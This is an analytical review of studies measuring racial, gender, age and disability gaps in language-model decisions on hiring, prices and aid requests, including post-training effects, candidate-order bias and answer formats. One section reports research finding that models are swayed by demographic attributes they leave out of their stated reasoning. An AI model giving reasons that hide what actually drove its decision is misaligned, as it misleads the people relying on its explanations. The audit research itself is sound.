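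The house results do not fit this pattern. Without details about the house, the racial difference in price was within the margin of error. Adding a description that included the size, age and location in Austin, Texas, created a gap of almost $27,000. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The extra detail had made an association between race and location relevant to the price.

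Some anchors also determined the answer more fully than others. In a question about a chess match, the anchor was the players' official ratings, 1800 and 1600. The standard rating formula converts that difference into an expected score of 0.76, which matched the average answer for every group. In the council election, the anchor was the $300,000 that the candidate had raised. This figure is little help in estimating the chance of winning unless the model also knows how much the opponent raised. Adding the candidate's figure raised the average estimate to 52% for White names but only to 45% for Black names.

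Salinas and colleagues describe the offers with an anchor as virtually identical across groups, which is true for the bicycle but not for the car. The $146 gap for the car was larger than the gap with a description alone, and the confidence intervals for Black and White names do not overlap.

Hiring decisions rarely come with a number that determines the answer. The hiring prompts used the candidate's previous salary as an anchor, which could narrow a name gap but carry over any discrimination in the candidate's earlier pay. Salinas and colleagues chose the first names that people most reliably associated with each race. Those names may also signal social class, which may explain part of the gaps.

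### Opposite gaps in different occupations

An association may also affect decisions in opposite directions, leaving an average gap close to zero. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) found this pattern for gender. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The prompts assigned the applicant's gender at random. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

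In tests of models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026). In occupations where more than 80% are women, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was almost zero.

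In a simulation of initial screening, small differences in scores led to larger differences in who passed. Women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, thinks this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other (quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026). It could explain some of the disagreement about gender, since two audits of the same model would get different averages if they used different mixes of occupations. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, reported discrimination against women that was strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The models have changed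 since then, so the choice of occupations may not be the only reason for the different result.

The pattern is what one would expect if a model associates occupations with a gender and acts on the association. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared the gaps with the make-up of the workforce and not with each model's own associations. The pattern also has exceptions. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested a model on more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs and found a gap in favour of women for chief financial officer, a job that men usually hold.

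In the PNAS study, gender affected the scores in two ways. First, the models wrote different résumés for men and women, with more emphasis on friendliness and helping colleagues in the women's. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time. Second, the models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, which is a decision effect.

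When the models received details of the candidate's education and experience, the résumés they wrote for men and women became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain the scoring gap. Asking the models to be neutral also made little difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

### Names compared with stated gender

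Most of these results come from prompts that stated the applicant's gender, which a real résumé seldom does. When the prompt stated gender, the models suggested salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In the occupations with the widest real pay gaps, the difference reached about $186.

The researchers instead used a first name to indicate gender. Antipov reports that five of the six models still suggested less for women in the occupations with wide pay gaps, while GPT-5.4 tended to suggest more.

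A name is a weaker cue to gender than a direct statement, which could explain a smaller gap but not a reversed one. GPT-5.4 may have responded to something else the names suggested, such as age or class, or it may treat an explicit mention of gender differently from a name. The second explanation would be more likely if the gap were still reversed with names matched on age and class.

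## How post-training changes the size and direction of the gap

The direction of name-based gaps has changed between generations of models. Most later models favour Black and female names, if they favour any. Associations in the training text therefore can't fully explain the gaps, because if they did, models trained on similar web text would favour the same groups.

### A reversal between model generations

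Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates, each with one Black and one White candidate, for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. Each of 14 models was tested on all 24,024 pairs. A similar test of gender used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

A pair contributes to the gap only if one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. With GPT-3.5, only the White candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs. The table shows the gaps for this model and four later ones. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

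| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. After correction for multiple testing, the preference for Black names remained significant in seven models. In the gender test, ten of the 12 later models significantly favoured women, and none favoured men.

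Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. It gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5. Those pairs favoured the Black name by roughly 2,180 to 1,460, a more even split than GPT-3.5's, but more of Llama's decisions were close enough for a name to change them.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. They cannot confirm this from their data, because they tested no base models and only one model from 2023. Developers also changed the pretraining text and the size of their models over the same period. Gao and colleagues argue that a common mechanism may have caused both reversals, since race and gender gaps correlate across models. However, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, at 5.80 points, and no significant racial gap.

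### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing an assistant with its own base model is more informative, because the two share the same pretraining. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) makes this comparison for ten pairs of models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 US occupations.

The researchers drew each candidate's education, experience, grades and skills from distributions based mainly on labour-market data. They then made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders, two races and disability or no disability. A short block of text stated these attributes, so the study measures responses to stated race and gender, not to names. Each model compared 70,800 pairs of candidates and answered "1" or "2" for each pair.

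The two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on each choice:

log [probability of choosing candidate 1 / probability of choosing candidate 2] = the sum of [weight × difference between the candidates]

A weight of zero means an attribute makes no difference. The table gives the weights for the matched pairs and what they imply when a candidate with the attribute competes against an equally qualified candidate without it.

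| Stated attribute | Weight, base | Weight, post-trained | Chance of being chosen, base | Chance of being chosen, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting values were small. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, which one would not expect if they simply reproduced employers' discrimination.

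Wang and colleagues estimate that Black candidates have a 9% advantage across all 20 post-trained models. They compare this with a meta-analysis in which human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. The shortfall was smaller, about 9%, in the large American experiment by Kline and colleagues. These comparisons are rough because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one.

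The advantages for women and Black candidates were smaller when a résumé had no work history. In the post-trained models, the weight for women was 0.136 with work experience and 0.096 without it, which is still an advantage. The comparison of matched pairs indicates that post-training caused the drop for both groups. Wang and colleagues liken it to the way employers expect less of a group when they lack information about an individual.

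### More biased, or better at the task?

The base models barely responded to qualifications. The regression predicted their choices no better than chance, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of about zero, compared with 0.29 for the post-trained models. A small demographic effect in a base model may therefore mean only that the model could not do the task.

Random answers can make a preference harder to detect. Suppose a post-trained model chooses a woman over an equally qualified man 53.2% of the time. Replacing four out of five of its answers with coin flips would lower that figure to 50.6%, the same as for the base models, and would also reproduce the base models' figure for Black candidates. The base models could therefore have the same preferences as the post-trained model, with most of their answers too random to show them.

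One way to allow for this is to compare the growth in demographic weights with the growth in the weights on qualifications, which was 235% to 352%. The weight favouring women grew by 396%, to 4.96 times its original size, while the qualification weight that grew most reached 4.52 times its original size. Relative to that qualification, the advantage of women became only 1.1 times as large. Across all the qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates became about 1.1 to 1.5 times as large. Wang and colleagues do not report these ratios, which are calculated from their figures.

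The same calculation can express each weight as years of education:

| Stated attribute | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Female | worth 1.2 extra years | worth 1.3 extra years |
| Black | worth 0.9 extra years | worth 1.0 extra years |
| Disabled | costs 1.6 years | costs 0.9 years |

On this measure, post-training hardly changed the advantages of women and Black candidates and reduced the disability penalty. The base weights are imprecise. The 95% interval for women runs from about 0.017 to 0.034, so a 1.1-fold increase cannot be distinguished from no change.

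The absolute increase still matters to applicants, who face the gap in the post-trained model because no sensible employer would screen résumés with a model that ignores qualifications. But the increase alone does not show that post-training created the preference.

### The same comparison with names

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer, using names from Kline and colleagues' experiment.

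Each prompt described two applicants for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and kept the other applicant the same. They ran every version 20 times, half with the changed applicant first, making 121,600 requests per model.

On average, post-training raised the callback rate for Black names by 1.5 percentage points relative to White names, and for female names by 1.1 points relative to male names. A few models account for much of these shifts. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured White names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and their post-trained versions showed almost no racial gap. Without these two models, the average racial shift is close to zero. In Nemotron Nano 3, the advantage of female names rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without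 that model, the average gender shift falls to 0.5 points but remains statistically significant.

The results for individual models are also evidence on whether post-training changed the preference or only made it visible. The base versions of Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Qwen 3.5 already weighed qualifications heavily. The table averages Bone and colleagues' rounded results separately for these four models and the other six.

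| Base models | Average change for Black names | Average change for female names |
|---|---|---|
| Four that already weighed qualifications | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Other six | +2.7 points | +2.2 points |

Where the base model could already do the task reasonably well, post-training did not systematically favour Black or female names. This comparison of models uses only ten of them and was not part of the study's plan, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the average shift comes from models that went from answering poorly to competently.

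The strong preference for White names in the two outlying base models may also be partly an artefact of having to answer with the applicant's full name. A model that ignored the vacancy could have produced whichever name was more probable as text. In Wolfe and Caliskan's frequency counts, Black and White names differ greatly in rarity for women but little for men. Granite's base version fits this explanation, with a racial gap among applicants under 40 of about 12 points for women and 2 for men. Gemma's gap was also larger for women, at about 10 points compared with 5 for men.

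Bone and colleagues found a more consistent change for age. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. The post-trained models also made the same decision much more often. At least nine of the ten rejected the same applicant in 17.3% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the base models. Most of that agreement concerned qualifications, but it gives applicants less chance of finding a model that favours them.

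### Which part of post-training could be responsible

OLMo 3 is useful for finding the cause because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the versions of the model saved after each training stage. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples, about 5% of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. They used another language model to check each example for gender, race and disability.

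Gender, race and disability were mentioned about equally often, in 5.8%, 5.1% and 4.6% of the examples respectively. But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Wang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why models chose women and Black candidates more often after post-training, but not disabled candidates.

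They also changed one attribute of a candidate and measured how far the 32-billion-parameter model's internal values moved towards choosing that person. At the last layer, post-training shifted this movement by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with different examples to see whether its choices changed. It also covers only three attributes. The internal shift was larger for race than for gender, but the change in choices across the ten matched pairs was larger for gender.

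The results with names do not fit this account well either. Bone and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whose base version favoured Black names by 2.0 points. That advantage disappeared after supervised fine-tuning and did not return in later stages. The advantage of female names stayed at about 2.5 points throughout, while the penalty for older applicants rose from 5 to 10 points. The same kind of training may therefore move a model towards Black candidates when race is stated but not when a name conveys it, although the two studies used different prompts.

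### Gender in stories, stage by stage

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak followed a smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its post-training stages. They collected 9,600 stories from it about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that gave the person's occupation and education but not their gender. A classifier then identified each main character's gender. It was right 90.5% of the time on a separate set of stories with a stated gender.

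An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that the model made the character female more often than the base model did.

| Version | Odds ratio for a female character | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

Post-training added more women to the stories, but occupational stereotypes persisted. Across all versions, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

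The largest increase came with supervised fine-tuning, but the prompt also changed then, which could account for some of the increase. The base model continued the opening of a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. The later versions all received the same prompt, but their intervals overlap so much that the further increases are uncertain.

In the fine-tuning data, female words such as "she" were 7.7% more common than male ones, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the increase in female characters. The model may have learned a general tendency from examples that do not mention these occupations, though the study did not test this.

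### Shift and slope

The stories suggest a way to tell apart the contributions of pretraining and post-training. For gender, an auditor can measure the gap in many occupations and describe it with two numbers:

gap in favour of women = shift + slope × share of women in the occupation

Here the share is measured from the average occupation, so the shift is the gap in an average occupation. The slope is how much the gap grows as the occupation becomes more female. If a model favours women equally in every occupation, there is a shift but no slope. The shift can still be zero when there is a slope, for example in a model that favours men as mechanics and women as nurses.

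A gap that varies across occupations in line with gender stereotypes suggests an origin in pretraining, because the training text links occupations with genders. Post-training can teach a general preference or rule, so the same shift in every occupation suggests that post-training caused it. This is an inference from the studies described here, and no experiment has shown that these patterns reliably identify the cause.

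Wang and colleagues' matched pairs give the most direct support. They ranked the occupations by their share of women. Their results imply the following chances that a model chooses a woman over an equally qualified man, for occupations with average pay and employment:

| Occupation | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of women | 49.9% | 52.7% |
| Highest share of women | 51.3% | 53.6% |

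Post-training raised the chance at both ends but hardly changed the difference between them. The regression slope fell from 0.054 to 0.037, but the change was not statistically significant.

This also suggests that post-training added a preference for women and did not only make the answers less random. If it had only reduced randomness, the slope should have grown about as much as the weights on qualifications, to roughly 0.18 or more. Instead, the slope stayed about the same while the shift grew. The base slope is too imprecise for this evidence to be conclusive.

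The occupation results published in PNAS in 2026 show the opposite pattern, with a clear slope and an average gap close to zero. Under this diagnostic, those gaps look more like a product of pretraining, but the researchers tested only finished models.

There are exceptions, because post-training can also create a slope and pretraining can also create a shift. In Wang and colleagues' study, post-training made women's advantage larger in better-paid occupations and deepened the disability penalty in occupations with more disabled workers. Before post-training, OLMo 3 already wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. An auditor therefore also needs to test the base model to see whether post-training changed the slope or the shift.

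The scale of measurement matters too. Take the odds ratio of 3.14 from the stories and apply it to three occupations:

| Female characters before | Female characters after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The regression by Gadhia and colleagues assumes that post-training multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it cannot test whether the shift in odds is uniform. Under this assumption, the shift in percentage points varies widely between occupations.

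### Biases that models do not mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that influence a model's decisions but that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Another language model suggested possible attributes from a sample of the applications and wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The researchers counted an attribute as unmentioned if it significantly changed decisions but the model being tested gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

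The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In six of them, all 22 gender effects that the models did not mention favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, discussed demographics so openly that the method excluded most of its effects. The gender and race effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

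The counts overstate the independent evidence because several effects are different ways of testing the same thing in the same model, such as changing "He/him" to "She/her" or "Neil" to "Neila". The name change also replaces a common name with a rare one. Still, chance would not produce effects in the same direction across three tasks and in models from several developers.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women for a software engineering job, although most software engineers are men and a gap that followed the stereotype would have favoured men. This fits a general shift towards women, but results from one occupation cannot show whether the gap also varies with an occupation's gender balance.

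Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, so that models trained to avoid disadvantaging minorities now favour them. They present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by comparing base models with their post-trained versions and by varying the occupation. Wang and colleagues did both, and their results give the hypothesis some support for stated gender. For names, Bone and colleagues' results support it much less, because the average racial shift depended on two unusual base models.

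### Why stated race and names may give different results

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, offer a possible reason why post-training might affect stated race more than names. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and others asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "walkman" and "grenade".

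| Type of question | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" matched with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training greatly reduced agreement with stereotypes but made the biased word matches more common. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the words "black" and "white", which can also mean colours. In a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model, they found that post-training made the internal values for these words resemble those for colours more than those for races. If the model does not treat the question as one about race, its training to avoid racial bias may have no effect.

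The rise to 91.4% is therefore poor evidence of growing racial prejudice. When the prompt told the post-trained model to treat the words purely as colours, the figure was almost the same, 93.6%. English often uses "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones, and the model may have been repeating that convention.

With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model matched the Black name with the negative word only 38.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The increase in biased matches therefore did not extend to names. Measuring how far post-training changed the associations of names would also require the base model's answers to the same questions.

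Sun and colleagues then tested their explanation on the smaller model. They replaced its internal values for "black" and "white" with values from a prompt that was clearly about race, and biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as races lowered the figure to 42.4%. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the examples also described racial disparities and may have taught the model more than the meaning of the two words.

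If post-training mainly affects decisions in which the model recognises race, its effect should be larger when the prompt states race than when only a name suggests it. The results of the hiring studies by Wang and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues differ in this way. The idea would also fit Tonneau and colleagues' finding that models often do not identify a user's race from a first name in a longer prompt. But the two hiring studies used different models, occupations and answer formats, any of which could explain the difference. Testing both kinds of prompt on the same pairs of base and post-trained models would test the idea directly.

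### Why stereotype benchmarks hardly change

These changes in decisions are compatible with the finding by Yahia and colleagues that post-training left stereotype scores almost unchanged. Those scores compare the probabilities of two sentences, and post-training can change a model's decisions without changing which sentence it assigns the higher probability.

A gender benchmark can also miss a shift because of how it calculates an average. Suppose a base model favours "she" over "he" by 2 units in a sentence about a nurse, and "he" over "she" by 2 units in a sentence about an engineer. Its average preference for the stereotype is 2. Post-training then adds 1 unit in favour of "she" in both sentences:

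| Sentence | Preference for the stereotype before | Preference for the stereotype after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2 | 3 |
| Engineer | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The average preference for the stereotype stays the same, although the model now favours women more in both occupations. A benchmark that counts how often the model prefers the stereotype would also show no change, because the model still prefers it in both sentences. Such benchmarks mainly measure the slope, while a hiring audit that averages over occupations mainly measures the shift, so the audit can detect a change when the benchmark does not.

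## How candidate order and answer format create or hide gaps

How a researcher collects a model's answers can also create or hide a gap. The researcher must choose the order of the candidates, whether the model may call them equal, and whether to ask for a score, a choice or a ranking. These decisions alone can cause two audits of the same model, with the same names and résumés, to produce different results.

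### Candidate order

In a hypothetical example, a model ignores names but picks the first of two equally qualified candidates 60% of the time. A researcher runs 1,000 pairs and accidentally lists the group A candidate first in 700 of them.

| Order | Pairs | Group A chosen | Group B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A first | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Group B first | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 460 |

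Group A wins 54% of the choices and group B 46%, a gap of 8 percentage points that has nothing to do with the names. With 500 pairs in each order, both groups would win 500 times. In general, for a model that ignores names:

gap = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Here p is the chance that the model picks the first candidate, and q is the share of pairs that list group A first. In the example, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Shuffling the order at random brings q close to one half, but rarely to exactly one half. In an audit of 100 pairs, group A could easily come first 55 times. If the model picks the first candidate 90% of the time, this imbalance alone creates a gap of 8 points. Showing every pair in both orders sets q to exactly one half.

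Position effects can be large. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. They also chose the candidate with a female name 56.9% of the time. Order does not explain this preference, because each pair of CVs appeared twice with the male and female names swapped.

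Labels can also create an apparent gender gap. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. Men seemed to have a 4.6-point advantage, although the CVs no longer indicated gender. The gap disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between men and women.

Bhetwal and colleagues found much stronger position effects in their fill-in-the-blank study of October 2026. They gave small, older models sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" and two given names to choose from. Across 300,000 answers, the odds of choosing the name listed first were 2.49 to 1 in the least affected model and 22.08 to 1 in the most affected, or about 71% and 96% of the time. Gender, the strongest of the name effects, changed the odds by a factor of 1.28 to 2.20. The position figures are regression estimates with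 all other terms at zero, so the average preference may differ. The paper also gives inconsistent versions for two of the models.

The order of the names was random, so the position effect probably did not create a large gap between groups, but it could have hidden one. Suppose a name reduces the odds of being chosen from second place by a factor of 1.5. In the model least affected by position, the chance falls from 28.7% to 21.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. In the most affected model, it falls from 4.3% to 2.9%, or 1.4 points.

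*AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by other models, uses simple arithmetic to show how position bias can hide a preference. If a model automatically picks the first item in 80% of cases and picks the favoured kind of text in 90% of the rest, and each kind appears first equally often, the favoured kind wins half of the 80% and nine tenths of the 20%. That totals 58%, so a strong preference looks weak. Under the same assumption, Rozado's figures would mean that women won about 59% of the choices that position did not decide, so position bias hid little of the preference there.

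At temperature zero, the order of the options can hide a preference completely. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores two options at 5 and 5.1 points, then adds 0.2 points to whichever comes first. The first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 or by 5.3 to 5, so an audit that puts each option first equally often finds an even split. With random variation of up to 0.4 points either way, the better option wins 62.5% of the time. If the extra 0.1 points came from a name, an audit would find no gap at temperature zero but a gap of 25 percentage points with this much randomness.

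Yin and colleagues saw this pattern in the older models GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model four pairs of paint colours of similar quality. At temperature zero, position decided at least 98% of the choices in all 12 combinations of model and pair. At temperature 1, the models showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12. Résumés gave similar results, and in one case the models' preferred résumé was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the other.

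The position effect also depended on quality, as the models tended to pick the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. An auditor therefore cannot measure the effect on strong applications and subtract it from the results for weak ones. Balancing the order still cancels the position effect in the group average, but each real applicant appears in only one order and may lose because of it.

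The software that turns a model's output into a decision also affects the result. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models on questions about stereotypes rather than on name audits. Eight were "decision models", a new kind of system that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Swapping two answer options changed less than 10% of choices in most of the decision models, but up to 73% in ordinary models that had to reply with an option's letter.

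### Forced choices and ties

If two files are identical except for the name, neither candidate is better. A model forced to choose one can't give that answer, so its choice depends on position, random variation or a very slight preference. The hiring study by Wang and colleagues used this forced-choice format.

A model may pick a winner even when its scores for the two answers barely differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to general questions and also score each answer separately, 50 times each. The separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average. In the comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's majority verdict for the same pair. Some of these disagreements may be due to the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomised between repeats.

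A forced choice can also bring out preferences for individual names. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons by Yin and colleagues, although both are common names for White American men. This is another reason to use many names per group.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested the effect of allowing ties, using nine open-weight models and 41,717 comparisons. They wrote 20 résumés without names for professional jobs in Sydney, and suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through the wording of an added section on community work, activities and interests. The languages listed stayed the same.

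When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked the résumé listed first. They selected the minority versions 39% as often as the Anglo version. US regulators generally treat a selection ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

Chen and Xiao's explanations for the ratio, position and a preference for more complete résumés, seem insufficient. Their main comparisons showed each pair in both orders, which cancels out the effect of position, and the Anglo and minority versions are equally complete. Their other forced-choice results also point to a much smaller difference. Against the same résumé without the extra section, the five versions won between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time, so the lowest rate was 93% of the highest. The figure of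 0.39 is therefore a poor measure of the models' preferences, even when they have to choose.

The ties do not prove that the models had no preference, because a model can tie two candidates while leaning slightly towards one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found something similar with a "don't know" option. Jev, a commercial decision model, chose that option for 99.5% of questions that gave too little information to answer, but the probabilities it gave the other options favoured the stereotype. Suppose a model gives "don't know" a probability of 0.90, the stereotyped answer 0.08 and the remaining answer 0.02. It always answers "don't know", so an audit that records only final answers cannot detect that the model gives the stereotyped answer four times the probability of the other one.

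### Yes-or-no answers and whole-number ratings

A yes-or-no question can hide a difference if nearly everyone gets the same answer. When Chen and Xiao asked whether to shortlist each candidate, most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their answers could not show a gap. Chen and Xiao therefore also asked for scores. Any difference between minority and Anglo versions shared by the models was below 0.13 points out of 100, so the yes-or-no question was probably not hiding much in this case.

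Whole-number ratings can hide or exaggerate a small gap when few applications are tested. Suppose a name adds 0.05 points to a model's underlying rating, but the model must answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. The answer changes only if the application was within 0.05 points of rounding up, which is true of about one application in 20. Over thousands of varied applications, the average measured gap is still close to 0.05, because each answer that changes moves by a full point. With 12 applications, there is a 54% chance that no answer changes and the measured gap is zero. If one answer changes, it is 0.083.

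A model can also answer yes whatever the question is. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. In the most extreme case, the probability of a correct answer was 1.00 when the more stereotypical sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model had answered yes in both orders, so the average of about 0.50 is not evidence that it could not tell the sentences apart. Averaging the two orders removes the position effect but does not recover the judgement that the question was meant to measure.

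### Rating and ranking

A direct comparison can turn a tiny difference between candidates into a clear preference. If a model's underlying score is 8.02 for one candidate and 8.00 for another, both may get a rating of 8, but the model will choose the higher-scoring candidate in a direct comparison unless candidate order or random variation changes the result. Rozado's results fit this. When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and no individual model showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing, but in direct comparisons every model significantly favoured women.

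The format does not always matter this much. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Arabic and feminine-sounding names had more influence when a model ranked candidates than when it scored them. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural cues, found similar demographic disparities whether the models scored candidates and drew up a shortlist or compared them directly.

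A model can even favour different groups in different formats. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an older study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing between job candidates but gave them lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. The question changed along with the number of candidates, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

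Lukk built FairFund-Bench (published July 2026) to vary these features separately. It contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, written by hand and modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Only the name indicates race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests shown together, or divided $10,000 among them. The table compares each minority group with White claimants.

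| Group | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

Lukk concludes that models favour minority claimants when rating them and penalise some of them when ranking them. The reversal is statistically clear only for Asian claimants, and these effects are all small. The reason for the hardship mattered far more. When the models divided the money, claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than claimants whose own choices had caused it.

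The ranking instructions required a different position for each claimant, so ties broke the format. The models sometimes gave ties anyway, and Lukk excluded those answers. Adding them back changed the estimated racial differences by no more than 0.002 positions, so the exclusions did not create the penalty. However, a model may still have ranked claimants in an arbitrary order when it would have tied them if the format had allowed it.

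In the money task, Lukk also compared obvious tests with disguised ones. In an obvious test of race, the model received four identical requests with names from four racial groups. In a disguised test, the requests described different circumstances, and Lukk rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with each request.

| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, race (median model) | 100% | 2% |
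| Equal split, gender (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average racial gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

Lukk infers that obvious tests understate the disparities that models produce in more realistic conditions. The difference between obvious and disguised tests is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the dollar figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. Random variation then adds to the average instead of cancelling out. This mostly affects tests where the stories differ, because a model that splits the money equally produces almost no random variation. If allocations varied randomly with a standard deviation of $500, chance alone would produce an average racial gap of more than $50 with the number of disguised tests Lukk ran. FairFund-Bench does not include a placebo version with four names from the same group, which would show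 how much of the $121 is noise.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran published a direct reply. They put Lukk's 40 names on 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications one at a time, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked applications in groups of four. The ranking prompt allowed ties, and some of the disguised tests used placebo names.

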